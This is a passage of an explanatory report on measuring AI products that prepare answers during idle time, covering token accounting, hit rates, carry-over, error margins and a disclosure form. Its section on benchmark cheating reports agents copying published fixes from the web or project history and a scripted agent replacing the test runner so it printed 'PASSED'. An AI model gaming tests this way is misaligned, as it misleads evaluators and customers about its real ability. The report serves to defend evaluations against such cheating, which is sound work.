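*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on accuracy against both dollars and tokens. Its software logs every model call and assigns it to a task. The published costs use prices from September 24, 2025, which users can update. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on one of the leaderboard's coding tests. A run of GAIA cost up to $2,829 "before accounting for caching benefits", so the highest figures may overstate what a user would pay.

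The tester could extend the leaderboard's log to cover preparation simply by adding an entry for each prepared context. The software could then record the idle calls in that entry and divide their cost among the questions about that context. Without such an entry, the total would leave out any work the developer did before the run.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting cached tokens and their effect on cost in June. Its cost per task now combines separate prices for ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses live measurements of a model's typical share of cached tokens rather than the share in the test run. This avoids distortion from test questions that arrive unusually close together. But the typical share covers many kinds of use, and someone who asks a single question about a new contract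 will benefit much less from the cache.

A cost per task can miss what a product would save by studying shared files once. In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase test, a model works on a business project that lasts several weeks and has many linked tasks and thousands of files. Many of the tasks share files, so notes from one could help with the next. But Artificial Analysis runs each task independently, and the model doesn't keep its earlier submissions. This keeps the tasks comparable but leaves those savings out of the measured cost.

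Some research on memory systems already reports the two phases separately. *LightMem* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters and summarises a conversation as it happens, then merges and corrects the stored entries later, when no one is waiting. On a test of memory for long chat histories using a GPT model, the system used up to 38 times fewer tokens than other memory systems across both phases, and up to 106 times fewer during the conversation alone. With a Qwen model, the two figures were about 22 and 117.

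Publishing both numbers is good practice, because a reader who saw only the larger one would greatly overestimate the saving. Fang and colleagues measured the cost of building the memory but left out the cost of searching it and answering from it, which they kept nearly the same for every system. Neither number is therefore a cost per question, and their "online" figure isn't a live budget, meaning a limit on computation after the question. A buyer would have to add the cost of answering before using these results in the break-even formula.

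### How free preparation misled cryptographers

Cryptographers faced a similar accounting problem long before AI developers did. They rate a cipher by the work an attacker needs to do to break it, and the attacker can do some of that work before having a target.

*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes an attack on any cipher with N possible keys. Trying every key takes N operations. Hellman's method also starts with about N operations, but the attacker does them in advance and stores a table of N^(2/3) entries. Finding each key then takes about N^(2/3) operations.

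DES, the US encryption standard at the time, had 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. With the table, an attacker needed about 2^37 operations per key, roughly 400,000 times fewer than trying every key. Hellman estimated the cost at between $1 and $100 per key and also stated how much work the preparation took. An attacker who wanted only one key would have saved nothing by building the table, so anyone who quoted only the work after preparation would have made DES look far weaker against that attacker than it was.

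Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that standard definitions of security had the same gap. Under those definitions, a system had 128-bit security if no algorithm could break it with high probability in fewer than about 2^128 steps. The definitions didn't count the work needed to find such an algorithm, so it could contain an enormous table of precomputed results without counting the steps taken to compute them.

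One of their examples was P-256, a widely used elliptic curve that experts believed offered 128-bit security. After about 2^170 operations of preparation, an attacker could find each key in about 2^85 operations. By the usual definition, P-256 therefore failed to provide 128-bit security, but the fault was in the definition. Bernstein and Lange stressed that the attack was no threat to users, because carrying it out would take far more computation than the ordinary attack.

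The break-even formula shows that the attack was unrealistic. With S = 2^170, B = 2^128, b = 2^85 and t = 1, n* is about 2^42, so an attacker would have to break more than four trillion keys before the preparation saved more compute than it used.

Bernstein and Lange considered several ways to repair the definitions. One was to measure an attack by the size of its hardware multiplied by its running time, so that the measure would include the storage for a huge table. An AI product's notes take up very little space by comparison, so the important correction for Product B is to count the tokens it used to write them.

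## Choose questions that test preparation without giving the answers away

Product B's 75% score depends on the tester's questions as well as on its budgets. A tester could move the score by 10 points or more by choosing different questions, without changing the product, the contracts or either budget.

### How the hit rate sets the score

A prepared system's score is a weighted average of two accuracies:

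accuracy = h·a_hit + (1 − h)·a_miss

Here h is the hit rate, a_hit is the accuracy on questions that the preparation usefully anticipated, and a_miss is the accuracy on all the others. Suppose Product B anticipates 60% of the test questions and answers 85% of those correctly. On the rest its notes are no help, so it scores 60%, as it would from a cold start:

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%

Another tester might choose questions that are harder to foresee, so that h falls to 0.2. The same product with the same notes then scores 65%:

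0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 60% = 65%

Both calculations assume that notes do no harm when they miss. But a model can treat a wrong guess in its notes as fact, as one agent did when it answered the football question with "England". The table shows what happens if misleading notes lower a_miss from 60% to 50%.

| Hit rate | Score if a_miss is 60% | Score if a_miss is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 57% |

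In the worst case, B scores below Product A, which has no notes and gets 60%. Preparation raises the score only when h is above (c − a_miss)/(a_hit − a_miss), where c is the accuracy from a cold start. With misleading notes, that threshold is 10/35, or about 0.29.

Part of the gap between a_hit and a_miss in the formula might exist without any notes, because questions that are easy to predict are often easy to answer too, as they were in the word problems that Lin and colleagues used. The tester can check this by running a cold start on the same questions and scoring the hits and misses separately.

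### Sampling questions and sorting them by predictability

No standard procedure exists for choosing these questions, so what follows is a proposal.

Real use is the best source of questions because it supplies the mix of obvious and surprising ones that the product will face. For contracts, the tester could sample questions that customers have asked, with their permission. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, finds tasks for its benchmark by tracing committed code back to its source. If no such records exist, people who work with contracts can read each contract and then write questions about it.

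The questions should stay hidden until the idle window closes, as in the specimen protocol for a prepared start. The developer of a hosted product may have a record of questions from earlier rounds of testing, so each new round needs at least some questions that nobody has used before.

Next, the tester sorts the questions by how predictable they are from the context. Lin and colleagues sorted theirs by the probability that a separate language model gave each question. A tester without such probabilities could ask several people to read the contract and list the ten questions they expect, then count how many people listed each test question. Either way, the tester should fix the groups before seeing any scores.

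Accuracy per group lets readers work out a score for their own mix of questions. Suppose B scores 85% on the most predictable third of the questions, 75% on the middle third and 65% on the least predictable third. Its overall score is 75%, but a customer who draws half their questions from the least predictable group and a quarter from each of the others should expect 72.5%. Small groups make these scores less precise. With 200 questions split into five equal groups, a score of 75% for one group has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so three groups may be better.

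A context-only baseline identifies questions that are easy to guess. Lin and colleagues let a model guess one question per context, which is too few for a product that can store dozens of draft answers. A tester could instead have a separate model read each contract, list the 20 most likely questions and answer them. The tester should then check whether the guessed questions match the real ones, as well as the answers, because a guessed yes-or-no answer is often right by luck.

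Customers ask some guessable questions, so a test of a product should include these in their natural proportion and report their share. A test of whether notes help with unfamiliar questions should score the guessable ones separately or leave them out.

The opposite baseline gives the model the question without the contract. If a model can answer a question about a lease without seeing the lease, a correct answer is no evidence that its notes were useful. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that learn a user's preferences, does something similar by placing some tasks before any relevant event in the user's history, which shows how the assistant answers when it has nothing relevant to remember.

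### Estimating the hit rate from stored notes

Testers who can read the notes can estimate h most directly by saving a copy when the idle window closes and comparing each question with it. *StreamMemBench* (2026) does something close to this for assistants with a memory. As the assistant works through a record of the user's life, the benchmark collects each entry that the assistant writes or updates. A separate model then checks whether the evidence for the upcoming tasks can be recovered from those entries. The task scores are based only on the assistant's replies, so the two measurements are separate.

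For contracts, a judge could count a hit if the notes contain the right answer or a step that saves a lot of work. A note that anticipates the question but gets the answer wrong is a miss, because it wasn't useful. The judge shouldn't know whether the product answered correctly, since a judge who knew would be tempted to count a hit for every right answer.

Word matching is a poor substitute for this judgement. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) searched 277,594 task-item pairings for memories relevant to the task. Word matching kept 841 candidates, and a model acting as judge confirmed only 42 of them. The count also depends on how strict the rule is. In another analysis, raising the cap on matches per task from 4 to 32 increased the number of memories counted as relevant from 64 to 355. A report should therefore state its rule for a hit, and a second judge should mark a sample of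 the same questions.

Two scoring methods can also agree closely. Hu and colleagues found that ProAct, the assistant that works between a user's messages, had anticipated 42.8% of predictable needs when scored by matching labelled facts, and 44.7% (703 of 1,572) when scored by a model's judgement. Product B's notes would have no such labels, so its tester couldn't count on the same agreement. These percentages leave out needs that nobody could have predicted, so to get h for the formula, the tester has to divide by all the questions instead.

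A note may be relevant to a question without improving the result. When Hu and colleagues raised ProAct's search budget from 4 to 16 on 50 scenarios, the share of predictable needs it anticipated rose from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns that users needed levelled off or fluctuated. Evaluators can rerun the questions without the notes to test whether they matter, or swap in notes from a different contract to test whether the content matters. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows why the swap is worth doing. Robots that had lost sight of the scene did modestly better when they could read their memory, but the experiments that altered the memory's contents did not establish that the relevant fact was responsible.

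### Preparation and possession of the answers

Preparation is legitimate if a real customer's system could have had the same information. A system that works out overnight that clause 14 overrides clause 9 meets this standard, even if the test then asks about exactly that, but one that downloads the answer key does not. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, applies much the same standard to agents. CAISI calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that goes beyond what the test intended and what would be available in the real situation. This can happen even if the answers were never in the model's training data.

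Idle time makes contamination easier. A system with web access could recognise a public benchmark's documents, find the published questions and answers, and copy them into its notes. If only the questions are public, it could solve them during idle time. That would take real reasoning, but it would push the hit rate towards 1 in a way that doesn't help customers. Product B would then score about 85%. Its answers would take few live tokens and no web searches, so a log of the live phase would show no sign of contamination.

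### Models that found benchmark answers online

In the documented cases, agents looked for answers during the task, when testers could watch them. The earliest figures, which CAISI published in late 2025, are small. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI searched its old test logs and found that models had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Only two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, had found Cybench answers this way.

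The numbers are far larger with newer models and a different benchmark. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which also uses real bugs that programmers have since fixed. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's history, which the testers had left in place. When Cursor removed the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

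A model that copies an answer might have been able to find it unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model copied published solutions on 351 tasks. It still solved 237 of those tasks when the site hosting the solutions was blocked. The share of copied answers therefore overstates how much copying raised the score.

On medical questions, too, agents that found answers did not always gain much from them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web before answering. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could have added little. On MedMCQA, another medical exam benchmark, a different agent found explicit answers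 to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% just before it opened a page with the answer and 79% just after, though the jump is exaggerated because an agent that hadn't yet settled on an answer counted as wrong. Finding only the wording of a question, or the article behind it, did not reliably help.

Cheating can rise or fall as models become more capable. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful runs for cheating. In much of the cheating they confirmed, the model found reference solutions in a project's history. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed cheating run rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it reached 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol and fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under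 different conditions, so the figures are better evidence about these runs than about the models' general honesty. Testers still can't assume that one model's rate will hold for its successor.

### Defences that also cover the idle window

Dan and colleagues used the strictest of these defences, which lets the agent reach only the server that runs its model while it works. They also removed the fixes from each project's history. They graded every solution in a fresh copy of the environment so that changes outside the submitted solution could not affect the grade. In the old setup, a scripted agent got full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed "PASSED".

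The same restrictions have to apply to a system that prepares from the moment it receives the documents, or its notes could already contain the answers. An auditor should read the log of the idle phase, the notes, and the record of each answer.

Blocking known sites one by one is not enough. Luo and colleagues describe repairs that blocked the recorded route to an answer but left another route open. They recommend replaying the old exploit, starting a new agent run, and auditing the new successes by the original standard. Limiting an agent to reputable sources may not work either. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources, had no leaks on the MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on a benchmark built from articles in PubMed, a medical database it searches.

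Testing a product without web access is a problem if the report makes claims about the product, because customers may rely on web search. Private documents with unpublished questions work better, because the product can keep its normal tools and the answers still won't be online. However, not everyone has access to such documents, and the test is no longer private once it is published.

A tester who has to use public material can alter it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this with public software tests, changing values so that the agent has never seen the expected outputs. In a public contract, the tester could change the notice period from 60 days to 45 and adjust the related clauses. A system that then answers 60 instead of 45 probably got its answer from somewhere other than the altered contract.

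### How benchmarks handle carry-over

Carry-over between questions can also give answers away. Suppose the third question about a lease begins "Since the tenant may leave with 60 days' notice". If the system keeps its conversations, it has the answer to the fifth question, which asks for the notice period. This carry-over is leakage, but if the system learns from the first few leases that notice periods tend to be in the schedule at the back, that knowledge would help a real customer.

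Most benchmarks avoid the issue by wiping the system between tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) does this in its stateless runs, where every task starts with a new session and a clean workspace, with no transcript, files, code or running state from earlier tasks. In its stateful runs, the same session and workspace continue through the whole series.

Comparing the two on the same tasks gives a simple measure, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes as

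ΔP_t = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

where P is performance on task t. The model, the task, the compute and the amount of text the model can read should be equal in both conditions. The meaning of a reset depends on where the system stores what it has learned. If it updates the model's weights, deleting its notes is not enough.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful example of this comparison for testers. It reports results on standard tasks run both in fresh sessions and in sessions of up to 40 tasks, with the same grading. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost an average of 5.9 points in the long sessions.

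All three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task in the long sessions. This matters for a score at a fixed live budget because work on earlier tasks can serve as uncounted preparation for later ones. Agents saved and reused small programs they had written to fetch data, and some of that reuse was risky. Runs with programs that stopped at a fixed number of records succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with programs that checked they had fetched every record. The researchers didn't assign the programs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

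Worse, carrying memory over from one episode to the next can lower a system's success rate. In the robot experiments in *Beyond Success Rate*, a system using one trained memory component succeeded on 18.4% of attempts when the researchers cleared its memory between episodes and on 10.2% when they kept it.

Benchmarks order their tasks to suit what they are meant to measure. Froger and colleagues arranged the assistant tasks so that completing one correctly never made a later one impossible, and put the coding tasks in the order of the project's history. Before each coding task, they restored the project to the version that task starts from. A later version would usually contain the fixes for earlier bugs, so with a random order the agent could see a fix before being asked to write it.

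*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) runs the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in one fixed order designed to test memory. Where possible, a task that should help with a related task in another project comes before it. The order also places some tasks before similar-looking ones that they shouldn't help with, which can reveal whether an agent applies old lessons where they don't belong.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa et al., 2026) covers six subject areas, each with a hidden regularity, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. This makes an improvement easier to interpret as learning. Systems built to manage memory did worse than models that simply kept earlier experience in their prompts.

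### A test for carry-over

A tester can check for carry-over by putting the same questions to the product under three conditions:

1. Full reset: restore the saved copy of the system before every question.
2. Planned order: let the system keep everything, and ask the questions in the order the test normally uses.
3. Shuffled order: let the system keep everything, and repeat the test in several random orders.

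Suppose Product B scores 75% with full resets and 82% in the planned order. B is carrying something over between questions, but the 7-point gain could come from learning or from leaked answers. If it came entirely from questions that each reveal one later answer, shuffling would roughly halve it and bring the score to about 78.5%, because the revealing question would come first only half the time. A gain that stayed near 7 points would suggest that B had learned something more general. The tester could check this by finishing with contracts from a different source that share no wording or facts with the earlier ones.

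If a system's score changes with the order of the questions, one question may be giving away the answer to another, but the change can also have other causes. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested agents that predict what will happen next in a task. With one memory setting, accuracy on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, was 38.0% with similar tasks grouped together and 42.4% with the tasks shuffled. The researchers think that grouping gave the memory too little variety early on. When a tester finds a difference like this, the next step is to find and read pairs of questions where the system does better on the second if it has already seen the first.

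Testers can't safely shuffle all material. *RoutePrism* (2026) points out that changing the storage order of independent records doesn't change the right answer, but reversing the order of events may. If a landlord amends a lease in March and again in June, a system that sees the June version first may reasonably treat the March version as current. The tester should keep each contract's amendments in date order and shuffle only the contracts and any questions that don't depend on an amendment.

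Small differences in score may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the system answers 20 correctly only when it keeps its memory and 10 correctly only after a reset. Memory then appears to add 5 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten even if memory made no difference. Repeating each condition several times shows how much the score varies from run to run.

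## Compare a product that prepares with one that does not, and write up the result

Product B could score higher than Product A because preparing in advance is a good way to use tokens, or only because Product B uses more of them. Three tests on the same questions can distinguish between these explanations. This design is a proposal, as no standard prescribes it.

1. Test both products from a cold start with 2,000 live tokens per question. Both should score about 60%. A gap here means that they differ in something besides preparation, such as their search tools or instructions.
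2. Give both products the same contracts and the same idle window, then ask the questions with the same live budget. A does nothing with the window and stays at 60%, while B rises to 75%.
3. Give A a larger live budget, equal to all the tokens B uses per question, including its share of the preparation.

Testers are most likely to skip the third test, but without it they can't tell whether A would have done just as well with the extra tokens.

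### The winner depends on the number of questions

B uses 20,000 tokens to prepare a contract and 2,000 to answer each question. As customers ask more questions about each contract, B's token total per question falls, and so does A's budget in the third test.

| Questions per contract | B's total tokens per question | A's accuracy with that many live tokens | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 82.5% | 75% |
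| 2.5 | 10,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 66.5% | 75% |

With one question per contract, A uses the tokens better and scores 7.5 points higher. With ten, B scores 8.5 points higher. The products tie at 2.5 questions, which is also the break-even point for cost when idle and live tokens have the same price.

A customer who asks only one question per contract might still prefer B. At 100 tokens a second, A would take 220 seconds to reach 82.5%, while B answers in 20 seconds.

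The figures for A assume that it keeps gaining 6.5 points each time its token budget doubles, up to 22,000 tokens. A tester should check this by running A at that budget. If A levelled off at 78%, most of its advantage at one question would disappear.

The tester also has to say whether the two products are matched on tokens, which suits a claim about a model, or on money. If an idle token costs a tenth as much as a live one, B's work on a single question costs the same as 4,000 live tokens. A would score 66.5% with that budget, and B would score higher even if each contract had only one question.

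If B lets users turn preparation off, the tester should also run B without notes at the larger budget. A and B may differ in ways unrelated to idle time, and comparing B with itself removes most of those differences.

### What happened when researchers matched the totals

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on agents that use websites. It tests three published methods that let an agent learn from earlier tasks by storing workflows, small programs or lessons. Each method uses extra model calls to build and search its memory. The paper compares these methods with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps per task instead of 10.

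The plain agent had the highest average success rate with each of the three models tested, on 655 tasks across four websites. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens per task, while the best memory method solved 41.0% using about 107,000. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than two of the other methods.

Comparing agents that use different numbers of tokens can mislead. On a discussion site, with both agents limited to 10 steps, stored workflows appeared to help a little, but the agent with workflows used about 25% more tokens. When the plain agent had 15 steps, it solved just as many tasks and still used fewer tokens.

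The agent used extra compute both to build the memory and to reread stored material at every step. B also has to reread its notes, but the figures for A and B above exclude reading to keep the arithmetic simple.

The match was only approximate. Agents choose their own actions, so nobody can fix in advance how many tokens a task will take, and the researchers controlled the number of steps instead. They also removed duplicated text from the web pages for the plain agent, but that agent still did better without this change.

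These results don't show that overnight preparation is a waste, because the agents built their memories during the test, did that work on every task, and seldom needed information from earlier tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues note that methods which prepare before deployment spread the work over many uses and need different accounting. For A and B, the table of questions per contract provides that accounting.

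Researchers can make such a table possible by reporting preparation separately. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) lists the tokens each method used to build its memory on 51 practice runs, the tokens it used on 50 test runs, and the total. On one task, the paper's own method used 4.9 million tokens to build its memory, and two other memory methods used 10.5 million and 12.3 million. A reader can divide the 4.9 million by any number of later runs, which gives 98,000 tokens per run over 50 runs and 980 per run over 5,000.

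### Report a grid of scores

A single score for B describes one idle budget and one live budget, but a reader may need a different pair. The tester can instead report a grid, like this one with invented figures for B:

| Idle tokens per contract | 2,000 live tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 66.5% | 73% | 79.5% |
| 5,000 | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
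| 80,000 | 76% | 77% | 77% | 78% |

Each column shows what preparation adds at one live budget. Preparation adds 15 points at 2,000 live tokens and nothing at 16,000, much as it did in the math experiments. The last row shows that raising the idle budget from 20,000 to 80,000 tokens has almost no effect.

Readers can also use the grid to find the best way to divide a fixed number of tokens between preparation and answering. Suppose a customer asks ten questions about each contract and has a limit of 10,000 tokens per question, or 100,000 per contract. Using 80,000 tokens on preparation and 2,000 on each answer gives 76%, while using 20,000 on preparation and 8,000 on each answer gives 78%. For a customer with one question per contract, the best choice in the grid under 22,000 tokens is to skip preparation and use 16,000 on the answer.

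*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that one method can beat another by being more accurate at a fixed budget or by reaching a fixed accuracy with a smaller budget. A grid lets readers check both.

A tester who can't afford the full grid could test only no preparation and 20,000 idle tokens, each with the smallest and largest live budgets. These four cells are enough to show whether the benefit of preparation shrinks when the product has more time to answer.

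### Test products whose idle work is hidden

Outsiders can run the first two tests on a closed product, but not the third, because they don't know how many idle tokens to match. They may still be able to detect that a product prepares. The following tests are proposals, and there appear to be no published examples.

The tester opens fresh accounts, half with memory on and half with memory off, and uploads a contract to each. In each half, one account gets the question immediately, another after an hour and a third after a day. Each account gets only one question, so that earlier questions can't affect later answers. The tester attaches the contract again when asking, so that accounts with memory off don't score lower just because they lack the text.

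| Comparison | A difference is evidence that | It can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh account and long-used account | Earlier use affects the answers | Whether the stored facts helped, or the work done on them |
| Memory on and memory off | Stored material affects the answers | Whether the switch stops background work or only hides its results |
| At once, after an hour and after a day | Something changed during the wait | How many tokens the product used |

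The accounts with memory off also control for changes over time. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 74% over a day with memory on, and from 60% to 62% with memory off. The 2-point rise can't come from memory, so it may reflect a model update or chance. Subtracting it from the 14-point rise gives an estimated effect of about 12 points for memory and background work.

If accuracy stays the same, the product may still prepare during idle time. It might finish preparing within seconds of the upload, so even the first score would include the benefit. It might also prepare only once a week, or skip new accounts with little history. OpenAI does not say how often ChatGPT's dreaming process runs.

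Opening a new account is safer than clearing an old one. According to razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories drawn from it, which the user has to erase separately. A tester can check ChatGPT's memory summary page for facts from the contract, but OpenAI describes the page as showing highlights, so a missing fact may still be in memory.

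The tester should record the date, country and subscription plan for every account. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI's rebuilt memory went first to paying users in the United States and was due to reach other countries and free users over the following weeks. Two testers in different countries could therefore have tested different memory systems in the same week without knowing it.

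If a closed product matches A with fewer live tokens, the tester can still report the break-even number of idle tokens and ask the developer whether the product stays below it.

### How large a gap has to be

A score from 200 questions would differ somewhat with another 200. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% margin of error. If the tester repeated the test many times with new questions, the true gap would be within the margin of the measured gap about 95% of the time.

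For two products with accuracies p_A and p_B, each tested on N independent questions, the margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N + p_B(1 − p_B)/N)

With 60%, 75% and 200 questions per product, this gives 9 points. B's lead of 15 points is therefore probably between 6 and 24.

Questions about the same contract are not independent, though. If a contract is badly drafted, a product may get most of its questions wrong. Survey statisticians handle this by multiplying the margin by

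√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per contract and ρ is the correlation between scores on the same contract. With ten questions per contract and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is √2.8, or 1.67. The margin grows to about 15 points, and a lead of 15 points is no longer clearly different from zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the correction can be even larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, which testers multiply by 1.96 to get the margin. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Testers should therefore calculate the correction from the scores instead of assuming a correlation of 0.2.

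Preparation probably makes the problem worse. B answers all ten questions about a contract from one set of notes, so an error in the notes can make several answers wrong. Repeating the questions with the same notes does not fully measure B's variability, so the tester also has to let B prepare some contracts again from scratch.

The easiest way to reduce the margin is to give both products the same questions and analyse the difference between their scores on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for both products, and taking the difference cancels out that shared difficulty. The table shows the margin on B's lead for different ways of arranging 200 questions. All the margins are based on an assumed within-contract correlation of 0.2, and those in the last column also on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two products' scores.

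| Contracts × questions | Different questions for each product | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 40 × 5 | 12 points | 9 points |
| 20 × 10 | 15 points | 11 points |

Testing more contracts with fewer questions about each gives a more precise result, although B then has more contracts to prepare. The number of questions per contract doesn't have to match real use. A tester can ask one question about each of 200 contracts and still calculate the cost for customers who ask ten per contract.

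With only 20 contracts, even these margins may be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points or when questions share a source. The closed-product test is also small. With 40 contracts and one question per account, it takes 240 accounts but gives only 40 answers in each condition. A 15-point gap between two conditions would have a margin of about 20 points, or 14 if the two are compared on the same questions.

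The third test needs more questions than the second because its gaps are smaller. Under the same assumptions, with 20 contracts and ten shared questions on each, the margins are about 9 points on A's lead of 7.5 and 11 points on B's lead of 8.5, so neither lead would be clear. The tester would need about 65 contracts with ten questions each to have an 80% chance of detecting either lead.

Published rankings often contain score gaps too small to interpret. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

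Models also vary from run to run on the same questions. Hajimiri and colleagues ran a plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash three times on one set of 187 shopping tasks. It solved 54% of the tasks at least once but only 42% every time. They also found that a plain agent could beat a memory method in one run and lose to it in another. A comparison of A and B should therefore include at least three runs, with the preparation redone for each run.

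### Published results often leave out the cost

Readers can do little of this analysis if the original report omits the token counts. Ding and colleagues argue that the inference budget is part of any claim of improvement. Without it, readers can't tell whether a better score came from a better method or from more computation. Ding and colleagues mention Lin and colleagues' work on sleep-time compute as one reason to include the budget, since a system can shift computation to before the question is asked.

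They cite an audit by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, as evidence that reports omit costs. The audit began when the researchers found two scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on the same benchmark. The two reports had used different software around the model, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

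They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure: the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. Each kind scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if disclosed. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four papers on older question-and-answer tests. All eight agent papers scored zero on cost. One of them, AgentBench, gave an approximate number of model calls, but the auditor did not count this because the paper reported neither tokens nor money.

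This is a small study. One person did the scoring in a single pass, and for two of the eight agent papers they read only the abstract and the project's web page, so the full papers may contain costs that the audit missed. The papers introduced benchmarks, some of them several years ago, so they are weak evidence of how developers report results now. Ding and colleagues repeat the finding but don't test it again. The audit supports the modest conclusion that prominent papers often left out the cost, and some newer rankings do publish it.

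The auditor found omissions but no false statements. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore suggest that the testing software write the disclosure automatically after every run, and provide a template. The template includes the run date because companies sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it. But it has only one entry for each kind of cost, so it would combine the cost of B's preparation with the cost of its answers.

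### A one-page disclosure form

The proposed form below extends their idea to preparation. The entries for A and B are invented and describe a test with 40 contracts and five questions about each. The costs are based on OpenAI's August 2026 prices for GPT-5.6 Luna, without caching, and assume that each contract is 40,000 tokens long and that B rereads it along with its notes.

| Entry | Product A | Product B |
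|---|---|---|
| Claim | Product | Product |
| Version, plan and test dates | 3.1, business, October 5–16, 2026 | 2.4, business, October 5–16, 2026 |
| Model and settings | GPT-5.6 Luna, default effort | GPT-5.6 Luna, default effort |
| Questions | 200 on 40 contracts, drawn after the idle window closed | The same |
| Starting states | Cold, and contract supplied 72 hours early | The same |
| Tools, notes and resets | Contract search and code, no web; no notes; reset after each question | The same tools and resets; up to 5,000 tokens of notes |
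| Idle tokens per contract, limit and use | 20,000 and 0 | 20,000 and 20,000 |
| Live tokens per question, limit and use | 2,000 and 2,000 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Cold-start accuracy | 60% ± 9 | 60% ± 9 |
| Prepared accuracy | 60% ± 9 | 75% ± 8 |
| B's prepared lead on the same questions | | 15 points ± 9 |
| Total tokens written per question, at 1 and 10 questions per contract | 2,000 and 2,000 | 22,000 and 4,000 |
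| Accuracy of A with B's total, at 1 and 10 questions | 82.5% and 66.5% | |
| Wait per answer | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Cost per question, at 1 and 10 questions | 1.0 and 1.0 cents | 4.3 and 1.5 cents |
| Wrong answers in the prepared test | 80 | 50, of which 11 repeat an error in the notes |
| Not known | How many questions customers ask per contract | The same |

The form should allow "unknown" as an answer. If the entry for idle tokens is "unknown", readers at least learn that the product may have used some, whereas they may read a blank as zero. The tester should also attach the grid and the log of token use, if they exist.

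B's developer could truthfully quote the 15-point lead from this form. Next to it, readers would see that A does better with the same number of tokens when customers ask only one question, and that B's extra accuracy costs about half a cent per question when they ask ten.

### OpenAI's memory scores on the same form

When OpenAI released its rebuilt memory for ChatGPT in June 2026, it also published test results. It compared three systems: the saved memories of 2024, saved memories with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the new version of dreaming in 2026. The first test used prompts that require a fact about the user, such as which camera the user owns. The second checked whether answers followed the user's preferences, for example by suggesting meatless recipes to a vegetarian. The third used prompts whose right answer changes over time.

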